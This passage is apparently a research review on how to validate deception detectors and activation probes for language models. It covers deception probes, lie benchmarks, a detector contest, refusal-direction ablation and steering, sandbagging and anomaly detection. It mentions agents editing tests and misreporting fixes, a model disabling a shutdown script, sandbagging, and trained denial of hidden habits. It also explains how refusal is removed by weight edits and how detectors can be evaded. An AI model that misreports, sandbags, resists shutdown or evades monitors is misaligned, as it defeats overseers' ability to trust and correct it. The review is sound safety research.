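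A balanced accuracy of 0.65 could mean that a detector catches 65% of lies and flags 35% of honest answers. Suppose an auditor believes there is a 20% chance that a model is lying when it denies having a hidden goal. If this detector does not flag the denial, the chance falls only to about 12%. Cooney and colleagues conclude that no current detector can support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. They think it is still realistic to hope that a detector can be one of several tools that help auditors decide where to look.

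Testing a monitor on verified examples of lying has an acknowledged limit. To verify a lie, researchers must show that the model holds a hidden belief, which is itself a form of lie detection. They can therefore build verified examples only of lies they already have some way of detecting, which excludes any model that hides a belief from every existing test.

### Cases from real work

The critics think studying agents is more promising, because actions can be evidence of belief. If a coding agent edits a test so that it always passes and then reports that it has fixed the bug, the edit is evidence against the report. A chatbot that only talks produces fewer such contradictions, and when it does contradict itself, it may be unclear which statement reflects its belief.

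Behaviour on real tasks also has more possible explanations, such as confusion, which Google DeepMind blamed when Gemini disabled a shutdown script. Current models may well not deceive anyone strategically in ordinary use, and if so, real tasks would supply no positive examples of strategic deception. They would still supply examples of altered tests and misleading reports. A developer can define these by what the agent did, and a monitor that catches them would be useful even if it doesn't reveal the agent's intent.

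### Whether simple lies prepare a probe for other lies

A developer might train a probe on simple lies and hope that it generalises. The most influential evidence that this can work comes from Apollo's deception probes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained these linear probes on activations from models they had instructed to be either honest or deceptive. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) describes how they then tested the probes in scenarios where the model deceived without being told to. In one scenario, the model plays a trading bot that receives an illegal tip. If it makes the trade, its manager asks whether it had inside information.

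*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies with false alarms on 1% of harmless ones. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2%. That would still be impressive for a probe trained on instructed lies if the test scenarios contained real deception. But the trading bot may be playing a role the prompt assigned it, so the critics' objection about role-play applies here too.

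Another possibility is that such probes detect the instruction to deceive. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), the probes responded when a model was under deceptive instructions, even if its answer was correct, and they could not distinguish successful from failed deception. A developer might still want to know that a model has such instructions, but the probe may miss deception that occurs without them.

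Results were less encouraging on Liars' Bench, which contains both prompted lies and lies that models learned in training. Cooney and colleagues report that Apollo's probes and detectors based on answer probabilities both had balanced accuracies near chance in many of its settings. They also cite Wang and colleagues, who found that probes like Apollo's performed poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku. In Cooney and colleagues' own tests on prompted lies from 31 open models, their detectors tended to do better on the more capable models, which suggests that capability isn't the cause of the poor results.

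Some of the failures on Liars' Bench may be due to its labels. In one setting, a user asks a multiple-choice question about biology, says that the right answer would help them build a weapon, and demands a single-letter answer. If the model answers wrongly but can otherwise answer the question correctly, the benchmark labels the answer a lie. When the critics tried this on Gemma 3 27B, it often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. A model that immediately explains its sabotage probably isn't trying to deceive anyone. Cooney and colleagues also found unreliable labels in this setting.

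Training a probe on more varied data helps, but only with the kinds of lie in the data. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on one of five types of true and false statement worked on the other four. They did poorly on sycophantic lies and on cases where the truth differs from what the user expects to be told. A probe trained on all these types together did well on all of them. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that a single general probe raised AUROC by only 0.032, whereas choosing the best probe for each type of deception raised it by 0.108. They chose the best probes with hindsight, and an operator could make the same choice only by knowing in advance which type of deception to expect.

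Aletheia's Quest, the contest that EleutherAI entered, tested many detectors on the same lies. Nineteen teams submitted detectors for three families of models with 27 to 120 billion parameters. In one track, detectors could use only text and a 9-billion-parameter language model as a judge. In the other, they could also use the monitored model's internals. The table gives AUROCs on the two validation datasets, Iris and Notus. The first four rows are the organisers' baselines, and the last two are EleutherAI's final entries.

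| Detector | Iris, Nemotron | Iris, Qwen | Iris, Gemma | Notus, Nemotron | Notus, Qwen | Notus, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model judge | 0.970 | 0.964 | 0.949 | 0.611 | 0.526 | 0.530 |
| Averaging probe | 0.475 | 0.950 | 0.812 | 0.548 | 0.617 | 0.464 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.479 | 0.989 | 0.753 | 0.507 | 0.480 | 0.583 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.491 | 0.854 | 0.338 | 0.507 | 0.495 | 0.705 |
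| EleutherAI, text only | 0.976 | 0.967 | 0.956 | 0.923 | 0.872 | 0.859 |
| EleutherAI, with internals | 0.987 | 0.992 | 0.983 | 0.905 | 0.932 | 0.871 |

The follow-up probe was nearly perfect for Qwen on Iris but no better than chance for Qwen on Notus. A developer who tested it only on Iris would have had no warning of the failure on Notus. After the contest, EleutherAI ran five linear probes on a wider collection of datasets, and each one ranked honest replies as more deceptive than deceptive ones on at least one unfamiliar dataset. An operator without labels for the new setting cannot tell from the scores that they have reversed.

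EleutherAI's entry with internals had a mean AUROC of 0.945, compared with 0.926 for text alone. Activations may account for little of this gain. The entry added the monitored model's own yes-or-no judgement of whether its reply was honest, and used an activation probe only when the transcript involved tools and the judge had found no factual claims to check. Teams could submit a new version every half hour, so the scores on these datasets are probably somewhat inflated.

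The text-only entry could have scored well even if the text did not reveal what the models believed. EleutherAI took 120 trivia questions, half of which Gemma 3 27B had always answered correctly and half of which it had always got wrong, and paired every question with the same reply, "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." The reply was a lie for the first half and true for the second. Three language model judges separated the two groups with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76, although all the replies were identical. Checking whether a judge could answer the question itself gave an AUROC of about 0.82. When the questions a judge could answer were analysed separately from those it could not, the judges showed no clear ability to detect lies.

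So the judges were probably using their own knowledge to guess what Gemma knew. This works because models learn from similar text, and it would fail for a secret that only the monitored model had learned. Many tests of lie detectors use trivia because the labels are easy to check, but those labels are also easy for another model to guess.

### Easy examples and annotated ones

A chain of thought is unfaithful if the steps it presents did not produce the answer. This differs from deception, but researchers who study it also have to construct examples of something they can't see. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) constructed examples in two ways and tested whether probes trained on them also worked on reasoning that human annotators had judged.

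For the first set, the researchers gave a model the correct answer to a maths problem and instructed it to write a justification. For comparison, they used problems the model had solved by itself. They kept the instruction out of the probes' input. For the second set, they took problems the model had got wrong and asked them again with a hint from the user suggesting the correct answer. They kept the cases where the model switched to that answer without mentioning the hint.

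Probes classified the instructed examples most easily and detected them in all seven models tested. But in Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on those examples had an average AUROC of 0.43 on annotated reasoning that led to wrong answers and 0.56 on reasoning that led to right ones, neither reliably better than chance. Probes trained on the hinted examples reached 0.62 on the wrong answers, which was statistically significant, and 0.56 on the right ones, which was not.

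The study gives stronger evidence against using instructed examples than for replacing them with hinted ones. An AUROC of 0.62 is far too low for an alarm, and in Qwen 2.5 7B the hinted maths problems did not transfer at all. Hinted logic problems transferred in Qwen but not in Llama. The annotated set also has only 221 unfaithful examples across the two models. Still, a team that chose the training data its probe classified best would have picked the instructed examples, and its own test results would not have suggested a problem.

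### The case for looking inside anyway

The research organisation FAR.AI draws a more hopeful conclusion from the difficulty of reading intent in text. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026) argues that a strategic deceiver has to keep its story consistent across many situations, so it probably needs a strong internal representation of the truth and of the fact that it is hiding the truth. A probe could read that representation without being as capable as the model it monitors. A linear probe also has no goals, so a model can't persuade it to collude.

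To show what text monitors might miss, FAR.AI trained a model to use the word "incidentally" whenever it answers a physics question, and to deny having this habit. The model denies it convincingly when another model interrogates it, but admits it when given a password. The password is a good way to check that the model can report what it is hiding. The example is less convincing as evidence of a limit on text monitoring, because anyone who compares enough physics answers can see the habit.

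Angelou and Smith doubt that deception must have a single internal representation that a probe could find. A chess program that searches through possible moves can find the better of two moves, but no single number in the program has to represent which is better before the search is done. Deception could likewise arise from many processes that share only their effect. They suggest studying the abilities that deception requires, such as modelling what a user believes, because these are more likely to have identifiable representations and are easier to test.

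FAR.AI concedes that generalisation is an open question and may be harder for probes than for language models, which start with broad knowledge of the world. Its argument is a reason to expect a usable signal in the activations, but testing is still needed to establish whether a particular probe detects that signal.

### Tests that don't need a label for every statement

In February 2026, FAR.AI brought together about 25 researchers to discuss such tests. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026) reports that they proposed around 30 and voted on which would be most informative. The participants gave low ratings to datasets of sycophancy and to transcripts of models that had simply followed an instruction to lie. They considered these too easy or too unlike realistic deception.

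One favoured proposal was to avoid labelling individual statements by using games in which players benefit from lying, such as Liar's Poker. If two equally skilled models play each other, each should win about half the games. Researchers can then give one of them a lie detector. If that player wins 60 games out of 100, the detector has probably helped, since luck alone would produce 60 or more wins only about 3% of the time.

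The detector might still help for the wrong reason. In a game like Werewolf, some players have a secret role that gives them a reason to lie, and the detector could learn to recognise the role instead of the lie. The critics, who also recommend games, suggest testing it on different games to rule this out. They also warn that current models may struggle to lie without a private scratchpad, and a detector with access to the scratchpad could just read the lie there. Games don't settle the problem of role-play either, because a player who bluffs is doing what the rules allow.

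A similar test uses debates and measures how often a judge reaches the right conclusion. A suspect model tries to convince the judge of a claim, and researchers compare the judge's accuracy with and without the detector. They need to know whether the claim is true, but not what the suspect model believes. If the judge is right in 70% of debates without the detector and 80% with it, the detector is useful for that task, even if it responds to something that accompanies weak arguments rather than to lying.

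In the workshop's highest-rated proposal, one team trains a model to carry out a secret deceptive task without setting off a second team's monitor. The second team may also interrogate the model. Because the first team knows the task, it is clear whether the monitor caught the deception. This is enough for Cooney and colleagues' weaker hope, which only requires catching the behaviour. To support claims about belief, the first team would also have to show that its model knows what it is doing. Unlike a fixed benchmark, the contest gives the first team a reason to look for deception that the monitor misses.

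## What does intervening on the model show about a detector?

When nobody can label a hidden state, researchers can still change the activations a probe reads and see whether the model behaves differently. If the direction a deception probe reads helps produce lies, removing it should make the model lie less often. If nothing changes, the model may have computed the information without using it.

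*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, uses refusal to show what each kind of evidence supports. Researchers may be able to decode refusal from a layer that plays no part in producing it, because something earlier in the model could affect both the layer's activations and the refusal. If changing the activations changes the refusal rate, researchers have shown that the intervention works under the conditions they tested, but not that they have found the only mechanism or that the intervention will work on new jailbreaks.

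### Adding a direction and removing it

Steering adds a multiple of a direction $v$ to an activation vector $x$:

$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

This tests sufficiency, meaning whether adding the direction is enough to produce the behaviour where it would not otherwise occur. Ablation removes the part of $x$ that lies along the direction, where $\hat{v}$ is $v$ scaled to length 1:

$$x' = x - (\hat{v} \cdot x)\,\hat{v}$$

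This tests necessity, meaning whether the behaviour still occurs without the direction.

A toy model shows how intervention results can differ from decodability. Its three activation entries are (1, 1, 0) for a harmful request and (0, 0, 0) for a harmless one. The model refuses when the first and third entries sum to more than 0.6. The second entry is a copy of the first but has no effect on later computation.

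| Direction | Separates harmful from harmless? | Added to a harmless request | Removed from a harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | Yes | Model refuses | Model answers |
| (0, 1, 0) | Yes | Model still answers | Model still refuses |
| (0, 1, 1) | Yes | Model refuses | Model answers |

The direction (0, 1, 0) decodes perfectly, but the model doesn't use it. The direction (0, 1, 1) passes both causal tests, although it combines the unused copy in the second entry with a third entry that is zero for every ordinary request. Adding this direction makes the third entry nonzero. Removing it turns (1, 1, 0) into (1, 0.5, −0.5), and the negative value cancels half of the first entry. Both interventions therefore work through a pathway that is inactive on ordinary requests. Barez and colleagues warn that steering can exploit unintended pathways, so they treat steering results as evidence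 of causal influence but not as an explanation of the mechanism.

Ablation can also miss a direction that matters, because another part of the model may take over its work.

### The direction that controls refusal

The best-known direction to pass both tests is from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues. They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the average activation on 128 harmless instructions from the average on 128 harmful ones. They did this at every layer and at each template token that follows an instruction, which gave them many candidate directions. They then tested the candidates on separate prompts and kept the one that worked best as an intervention. Removing it suppressed refusal and adding it induced refusal, with little other change to the model.

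The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 new harmful instructions. When the researchers removed the direction at every layer and token, the models refused much less often and gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

They also removed the direction permanently by editing the models' weights, which is mathematically equivalent to ablation. The table shows how often six of the models then gave harmful answers to 159 harmful requests:

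| Model | Unedited | Edited | Edited, without the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The edit disabled Qwen's protection with or without the default system prompt. But the edited 70B Llama 2 model still almost never gave a harmful answer when used with its default prompt, which contains explicit safety guidelines. So whether the direction is necessary depends on the test conditions, the kind of limit Joshi and colleagues have in mind.

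Later studies have also found more than one direction that controls refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues identified infinite families of directions that can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal and found a distinct direction for each. Steering along any of them produced the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Steering alone would therefore have suggested a single mechanism, but ablation showed that several components of refusal remained.

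An operator also needs to know which behaviour a direction causes. *Minionese* describes work by Zhao and colleagues, who found one direction for harmfulness at the tokens of the instruction and another for refusal at the tokens after it. Under some jailbreaks, the model still represented the request as harmful but no longer refused it. Arditi and colleagues found that attacks using a specially chosen suffix suppress the refusal direction. A monitor that reads the refusal direction could therefore miss successful attacks, even though the direction passed both causal tests for refusal. The harmfulness direction would probably be better for detecting harmful requests.

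### What the controls rule out

A large enough change to its activations will disrupt any model, so a change in behaviour means little without controls. Researchers can compare the detector's direction with random ones of the same length, much as Anthropic did with random features on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They can also test a direction at a right angle to the detector's, or apply the detector's direction at a different layer to see whether the location matters. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is already nearly at a right angle to the detector's, so the right-angle control adds most when researchers choose a direction along which real activations vary.

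An audit published in August 2026 applied such controls to a probe for refusal and also examined two other probes. Because it is a forum post by one person, who both chose the probes and designed the tests, it is more useful as a worked example than as evidence about how often probes fail.

The refusal direction served as a case that ought to pass. The author matched harmful and harmless prompts so that both contained the same trigger words. The direction separated them with an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.59 for text statistics. The interventions gave these results:

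| Intervention | Effect of the refusal direction | Comparison with controls |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the direction | Refusal rate fell from 0.79 to 0.47 | A random direction changed it by −0.02 |
| Adding the direction | Refusal rate reached 0.98 | It beat random, orthogonal and wrong-layer controls by 0.34 to 0.50 |
| Subtracting the direction | Refusal rate moved by 0.18 | An orthogonal direction moved it by 0.17 |

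Removing the direction eliminated about two fifths of the refusals, so the direction was necessary for some of them but not all. Removing a random direction is a weak control for this ablation. In a model with 4,096 entries per activation vector, it takes away on average only 1/4,096 of the vector's squared length, so it would rarely change anything. Removing a direction that carries as much of the activations' variation as the refusal direction would be a harder test.

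Subtracting the direction did no better than its control, so the audit did not reach its strongest verdict. Unlike ablation, subtraction can push an activation past zero, into a region the model may never reach by itself. The poor result could therefore be due more to the intervention than to the direction.

The second probe was supposed to detect whether a model believes it is being monitored. Its AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.50 when the author deleted one tag from the prompt, whereas deleting a random passage of the same length made little difference. Ablating the probe's direction did not remove the behaviour. The author concludes that the probe was responding to the tag rather than to a belief.

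The probe may be detecting the tag rather than the model's belief that it is being monitored, but deleting the tag cannot establish this. The model could tell that it was being monitored only from the tag. Without it, the model would have had no reason to believe different things in the two conditions, and even a perfect probe for the belief would have fallen to 0.50. A better test would announce the monitoring in other words and check whether the probe still responded.

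The third case was Apollo's deception probe. It beat a baseline built on surface features, even on a dataset not used to tune it. But the author found no published test of whether steering along the probe's direction changes the model's behaviour, so the audit's verdict was "insufficient". The author does not present this as a finding against the probe.

### When steering does nothing

The audit also cites an earlier result, in which steering along a direction for evaluation awareness recovered less than 5% of "the behavior" although the direction had an AUROC of about 0.83. The figures come from *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), but the behaviour in that paper was sandbagging on instruction, not evaluation awareness. The AUROC, 0.829 before rounding, is that of the best of six probes, and the probe selected for later experiments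 had an AUROC of 0.816.

Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. The model answered 58.6% correctly, but only 15.6% when the prompt told it to underperform. They then measured how much of this 43-point gap each intervention closed. The accuracies in the middle four rows follow from the recovery rates:

| Condition | Gap recovered | Accuracy |
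|---|---|---|
| Told to underperform | 0% | 15.6% |
| Steered with a linear probe | Under 5% | Under 17.8% |
| Steered with an unrelated feature for Japanese emoticons | 21.8% | 25.0% |
| Steered with the best autoencoder feature | 25% | 26.4% |
| Prompt suffix about being in deployment | 83% | 51.3% |
| Not told to underperform | 100% | 58.6% |

The emoticon feature did almost as well as the best feature, which casts doubt on the whole comparison. The questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%, and with 1,000 questions, 26.4% is within sampling error of that. The steered model may have stopped deliberately choosing wrong answers without recovering any knowledge. Nguyen and colleagues say it is unclear whether steering changed the model's beliefs or added targeted noise.

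For the linear probes, Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the model doesn't use its representation of being tested when it sandbags on these questions. That is plausible, since the prompt had already told it what to do. The steering may also have been too weak, because they tried only two strengths in each direction. Neither explanation is evidence against the probe as a detector of evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* measures a behaviour more closely related to the direction, steering six open models and using GPT-5.4 to judge how much they express awareness of being evaluated.

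### Does an alarm have to read a cause?

A monitor could detect deception by reading a reliable symptom of it that plays no part in producing the lie. Similarly, a blood test can detect an infection by looking for antibodies, because infection reliably produces them. Injecting someone with the antibodies would not give them the infection, and removing the antibodies would not cure it, so the antibodies would fail both causal tests even though the blood test works.

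Barez and colleagues leave room for this view by asking whether anyone would still need mechanistic understanding if they could guarantee a system's safety in some other way. They also cite the sleeper agents, whose hidden policy left a signature that a probe could detect. Even so, they expect mechanistic analysis to remain indispensable in the near term, partly because it can diagnose failures that behavioural tests miss.

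The case for relying on a symptom is strong for harmful requests. The alarm can be right whether or not the model acts on the harmfulness, and operators can use fresh labels to check that the symptom still accompanies the target. They may have no such check for deceptive intent, where a direction that is necessary for lying has an advantage because the model cannot lie without it. But researchers can establish necessity only under the conditions they test, and the Llama 2 results show how much a system prompt can change.

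### Causal features on unfamiliar data

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether causal features make more robust predictors. They predicted whether Llama 3 8B would answer a prompt correctly, which is easy to check.

In one task, the model has to say whether an item's price lies between two bounds. The researchers hypothesize the steps the model takes, such as comparing the price with each bound, and look for the part of the activations that stores an intermediate result. To confirm that they have found it, they copy that part from one prompt's run into another's and check that the answer changes as the hypothesis predicts. Finally, they alter the prompts in ways that should not affect the right answer, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign.

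Their strongest method, counterfactual simulation, copies the stored result from a new prompt into runs the model is known to get right. If the model then gives the answers the hypothesis predicts, the method rates the model as likely to answer the new prompt correctly. It raised average AUROC on altered prompts by 13.84% over earlier methods and did best on eight of the ten alterations.

This gain combines a causal location with a new method. Comparing the same kind of probe at two locations isolates the effect of the location. One probe reads the last token of the prompt, a common default, and the other reads the part that the researchers had identified as causal:

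| Task | Alteration | Familiar prompts, last token | Familiar prompts, causal part | Altered prompts, last token | Altered prompts, causal part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price within bounds | Currency | 0.955 | 0.955 | 0.627 | 0.693 |
| | Typing errors | 0.955 | 0.955 | 0.840 | 0.862 |
| Choosing the right name | Language | 0.822 | 0.914 | 0.607 | 0.806 |
| | Rephrasing | 0.822 | 0.914 | 0.444 | 0.665 |
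| Recalling facts | Language | 0.895 | 0.895 | 0.808 | 0.910 |
| | Different examples | 0.895 | 0.895 | 0.858 | 0.917 |
| Exam questions | Option symbols | 0.804 | 0.804 | 0.784 | 0.784 |
| | Distracting text | 0.804 | 0.804 | 0.694 | 0.694 |
| Following an instruction | Greater length | 0.940 | 0.940 | 0.830 | 0.828 |
| | Rephrasing | 0.940 | 0.940 | 0.648 | 0.650 |

On the price and fact tasks, the two probes tied on familiar prompts, but the causal probe did better on all four altered sets. A developer could not have discovered this from the original test data. On the last two tasks, the probes performed almost equally, perhaps because the last token already carried the causal information. Across all ten alterations, the causal probe averaged 0.78 and the other probe 0.71. However, a probe on background parts of the activations beat the causal probe on three of the ten, most clearly when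 the researchers rephrased the name task (0.749 against 0.665).

Representations that affect a model's behavior do not always predict it well. Huang and colleagues found representations in early layers that strongly affected the model's answer but were poor at predicting whether it would be correct. They think the model computes these representations easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. Similarly, some features steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 but detected its misconduct poorly.

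The study is good evidence for using causal features to predict what a model will do. It is less informative about monitors for a property of the input, which the model may represent without acting on it. Applying the method to deception would require a hypothesis about the steps that produce a lie, and prompts for which researchers know the intermediate results. Huang and colleagues show that partial knowledge of the steps can be enough, but they still had correct answers to check against in those cases.

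Joshi and colleagues argue that causal analysis can help specify when success on a proxy task should carry over to new conditions. They want researchers to state which quantity they are estimating, which interventions they used, and which other explanations would fit the same results. They cite a study in which removing a circuit suppressed a behaviour on the test set, but the circuit proved brittle when the data changed. A successful intervention therefore needs testing on new data, as a successful probe does.

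### What a complete explanation would have to pass

A developer might claim to know the whole mechanism behind a behaviour, not just one direction that influences it. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024; published at ICML 2025) sets out conditions that such a claim should satisfy. The explanation has to be a human-readable program divided into as many steps as the model. At each step $i$, it also needs a translation $\alpha_i$ from activations to the program's states and a translation $\gamma_i$ from those states back to activations.

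The explanation then has to pass four tests, which Palumbo and colleagues call axioms:

| | From the start up to step $i$ | Step $i$ alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Internal states match** | The program reaches the same state as the translated activations | Given the model's own previous state, the program computes the right next state |
| **Output survives replacement** | Replacing all the model's steps so far with the program's leaves the output unchanged | Replacing one step leaves the output unchanged |

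Write $m_i(x)$ for the model's activations after $i$ steps on input $x$, and $e_i(x)$ for the program's state. The upper left test then requires, at every step,

$$\Pr\big[\alpha_i(m_i(x)) = e_i(x)\big] \ge 1 - \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the error rate that the developer accepts. The tests need no labelled data, because they compare the model with its explanation and not with the right answer.

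Errors can build up across steps, so testing each step separately is not enough. If each of 20 steps fails on up to 2% of inputs, the whole chain could fail on up to 40%. With 50 such steps, it could fail on every input.

Palumbo and colleagues applied the tests to a two-layer model that decides whether a logical formula with ten clauses and up to five variables can be true. By their account, the first layer sorts the formula into clauses, and the second tries out assignments of true and false to the variables. They compared a simpler and a more complex description of the second step. The simpler one did not match the model's internal state on up to 30.9% of formulas, compared with 18.2% for the complex one. But when they substituted each description into the model, the simpler one changed the output on at most 0.3% of formulas, and the complex one on at most 1.3%. If they had checked only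 outputs, they would have preferred the simpler description, even though it was less accurate about the inside of the model.

The results also depend on what counts as a match. The account of the first layer matched the model on every test formula when the researchers ignored the order of the two terms in a clause. When they counted order, the error rate rose to as much as 85%. They also tested an explanation of a one-layer model that adds numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by 113. The explanation passed when they treated states with the same later effects as equal, but when they instead rounded the values to one decimal place, the error rate for one step was 100%.

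Palumbo and colleagues regard the four tests as necessary but perhaps not sufficient. In their terms, a probe resembles the translation $\alpha_i$ at one step, and the refusal experiments add an intervention on one direction, but neither provides the program. A developer would have to write that program before applying any of the four tests to deceptive intent.

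## What criteria apply when the mechanism is unknown?

Doctors often have to decide whether to trust a treatment before anyone can explain why it works. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although how it works remains uncertain. Defenders of opaque AI systems cite such cases to argue that good results can be enough.

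### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The argument for putting accuracy ahead of explanation is based on the poor record of medical theories. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning, but clinical trials showed that this was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. Researchers stopped the trial early because they had higher rates of cancer and death than the control group. About half of the drugs that enter the last phase of testing fail. If plausible explanations are wrong this often, rejecting a more accurate diagnostic tool because nobody can explain it could lead to avoidable deaths.

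One reply is that a tool's accuracy helps patients only if doctors interpret its output well, so a less accurate tool that they understand might lead to better outcomes. That may be true, but a trial could settle it by comparing patients' outcomes under the two tools. The reply is therefore a better reason to test how doctors perform with each tool than to require explanations in general.

A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia is a better example of why it helps to look inside a model. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true in the existing records because hospitals sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, but using the prediction to send them home would have been dangerous. The researchers preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and correct the weight given to asthma. More testing on the same records would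 not have exposed the problem. A trial in which the model decided who got intensive care would have exposed it, but patients might have died.

The medical precedent also depends on observable outcomes. Patients who take aspirin can report whether their pain has gone, and researchers can count deaths in a trial. Operators who screen for harmful requests can similarly check a monitor against the experts' labels. Deceptive intent has no comparable outcome to check against, so aspirin's success is no reason to trust a probe meant to detect it.

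### Extending a result to new cases

The Russo–Williamson thesis, from the philosophy of medicine, takes the opposing view. It holds that to establish a causal claim in the health sciences, researchers need evidence of a correlation and also of a mechanism that connects cause and effect, because a correlation alone might come from a third factor that affects both.

Critics reply that a large randomised trial rules out most third factors, so doctors can know that a drug works without knowing how. Defenders can answer that the thesis requires only evidence that some mechanism exists, which a good trial may provide. On this reading, aspirin is no longer a counterexample, but the thesis can also be satisfied without describing the mechanism.

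Validating a monitor as an alarm doesn't require a causal claim, since its score only has to correlate with the target property. The mechanism matters when an operator wants to apply a result to cases unlike those in the test. Aristotle's example was a healer who knows from experience that chicken is healthy. Someone who also knows that it is healthy because it is lean can recommend other lean meats without trying each one.

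In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) define understanding a network partly by whether knowledge of its mechanisms helps people predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs. They mention image models that identify fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Such a model might do well on a test set of anglers' photographs but fail on fish underwater. A researcher who knew that the model relied on fingers could predict this failure. With only the test scores, the researcher would have to collect underwater photographs to discover it.

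Without knowledge of the mechanism, an operator can still extend a result to a new mixture of familiar cases. If $p_k$ is the share of attacks of kind $k$ and $d_k$ is the detection rate for that kind, the overall detection rate is

$$d = \sum_k p_k d_k$$

Suppose that an operator has tested a monitor on two kinds of attack, and that a third appears in new traffic:

| Where the attack is hidden | Share in the test | Share in new traffic | Detection rate |
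|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 90% | 50% | 95% |
| Emails | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Images | 0% | 30% | Unknown |

The monitor caught 89.5% of the attacks in the test. If its catch rates for web pages and emails stay the same, it will catch between 55.5% and 85.5% of attacks in the new traffic, depending on how many of the image attacks it catches. Knowing what the monitor responds to might narrow that range, but so would testing it on a few dozen image attacks. Mechanistic knowledge is more useful when nobody can collect the new cases, as with models that don't exist yet. Barez and colleagues list the question of when mechanistic understanding is necessary among the field's open problems.

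### Flagging the unusual without explaining the usual

Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to use a model's mechanism without requiring a person to understand it. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, proposed it in 2022. In his example, an AI system guards a diamond, and a camera is meant to show whether the diamond is still there.

Developers first collect cases in which they are confident that nothing is wrong. In these cases, the system predicts that the camera will show a diamond because the diamond is really there. An automated procedure then looks for an explanation of that prediction, though the explanation may be far too long for anyone to read. When a new case arrives, the procedure checks whether the same explanation accounts for the output. If the system now predicts a picture of a diamond because someone has tampered with the camera, the old explanation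 no longer fits, even though the prediction is the same, and the detector raises an alarm.

Nobody can yet produce such explanations for large language models, so experiments use statistical substitutes. One common substitute records activations on trusted cases and measures how far a new activation vector $x$ lies from them, taking into account which entries usually vary together. If $\mu$ is the average of the trusted vectors and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

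$$D^2(x) = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

Suppose that activations have two entries, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and that the entries have a correlation of 0.9:

| Activation | Ordinary squared distance from the average | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 8 | 4.2 |
| (1, −1) | 2 | 20 |

Neither entry of (1, −1) is unusual by itself, but the combination is, because the two entries normally rise and fall together.

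EleutherAI tested detectors of this kind on "quirky" models, which it had trained to answer correctly or make systematic errors depending on a name in the prompt. Some detectors separated normal from anomalous cases well on some tasks, but none worked on every model and task. As with Anthropic's sleeper agents, even the good results may not apply to behaviour that arises without such training.

Anomaly detection is attractive for finding deceptive intent because it needs no labelled examples of deception, but an alarm shows only that something is unusual. A coding assistant might trigger one when it meets an unfamiliar programming language. If the trusted cases include unnoticed deception, the detector will treat deception as normal. An attacker who can query the detector could also search for inputs that keep the activations close to the trusted ones. An anomaly detector therefore needs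 to be validated with the same kinds of evidence as a probe.

### Eight criteria and the claims that depend on them

None of the following criteria requires an account of the mechanism. They collect the kinds of evidence that matter when an operator has to judge a monitor by its results:

| Criterion | Evidence needed | Claim lost if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Stated intended use | A written target property, population, decision and error budget | The monitor is fit for its use |
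| Independent labels | Labels from a source that doesn't rely on the monitor, with an estimate of how often they are wrong | The monitor detects a known share of target cases |
| Capable text-only baseline | Results for a strong text monitor with the same information, alone and combined with activations | Activations improve detection |
| Nuisance tests | Scores before and after edits to likely nuisances, and on cases where nuisance and target disagree | The score tracks the target and not one of those nuisances |
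| Threshold fixed in advance | Enough separate harmless cases to set the threshold, and test data that played no part in the choice | The alarm stays within its error budget |
| Tests under expected shifts | Error rates for each kind of traffic that the operator expects | The results extend beyond the original test data |
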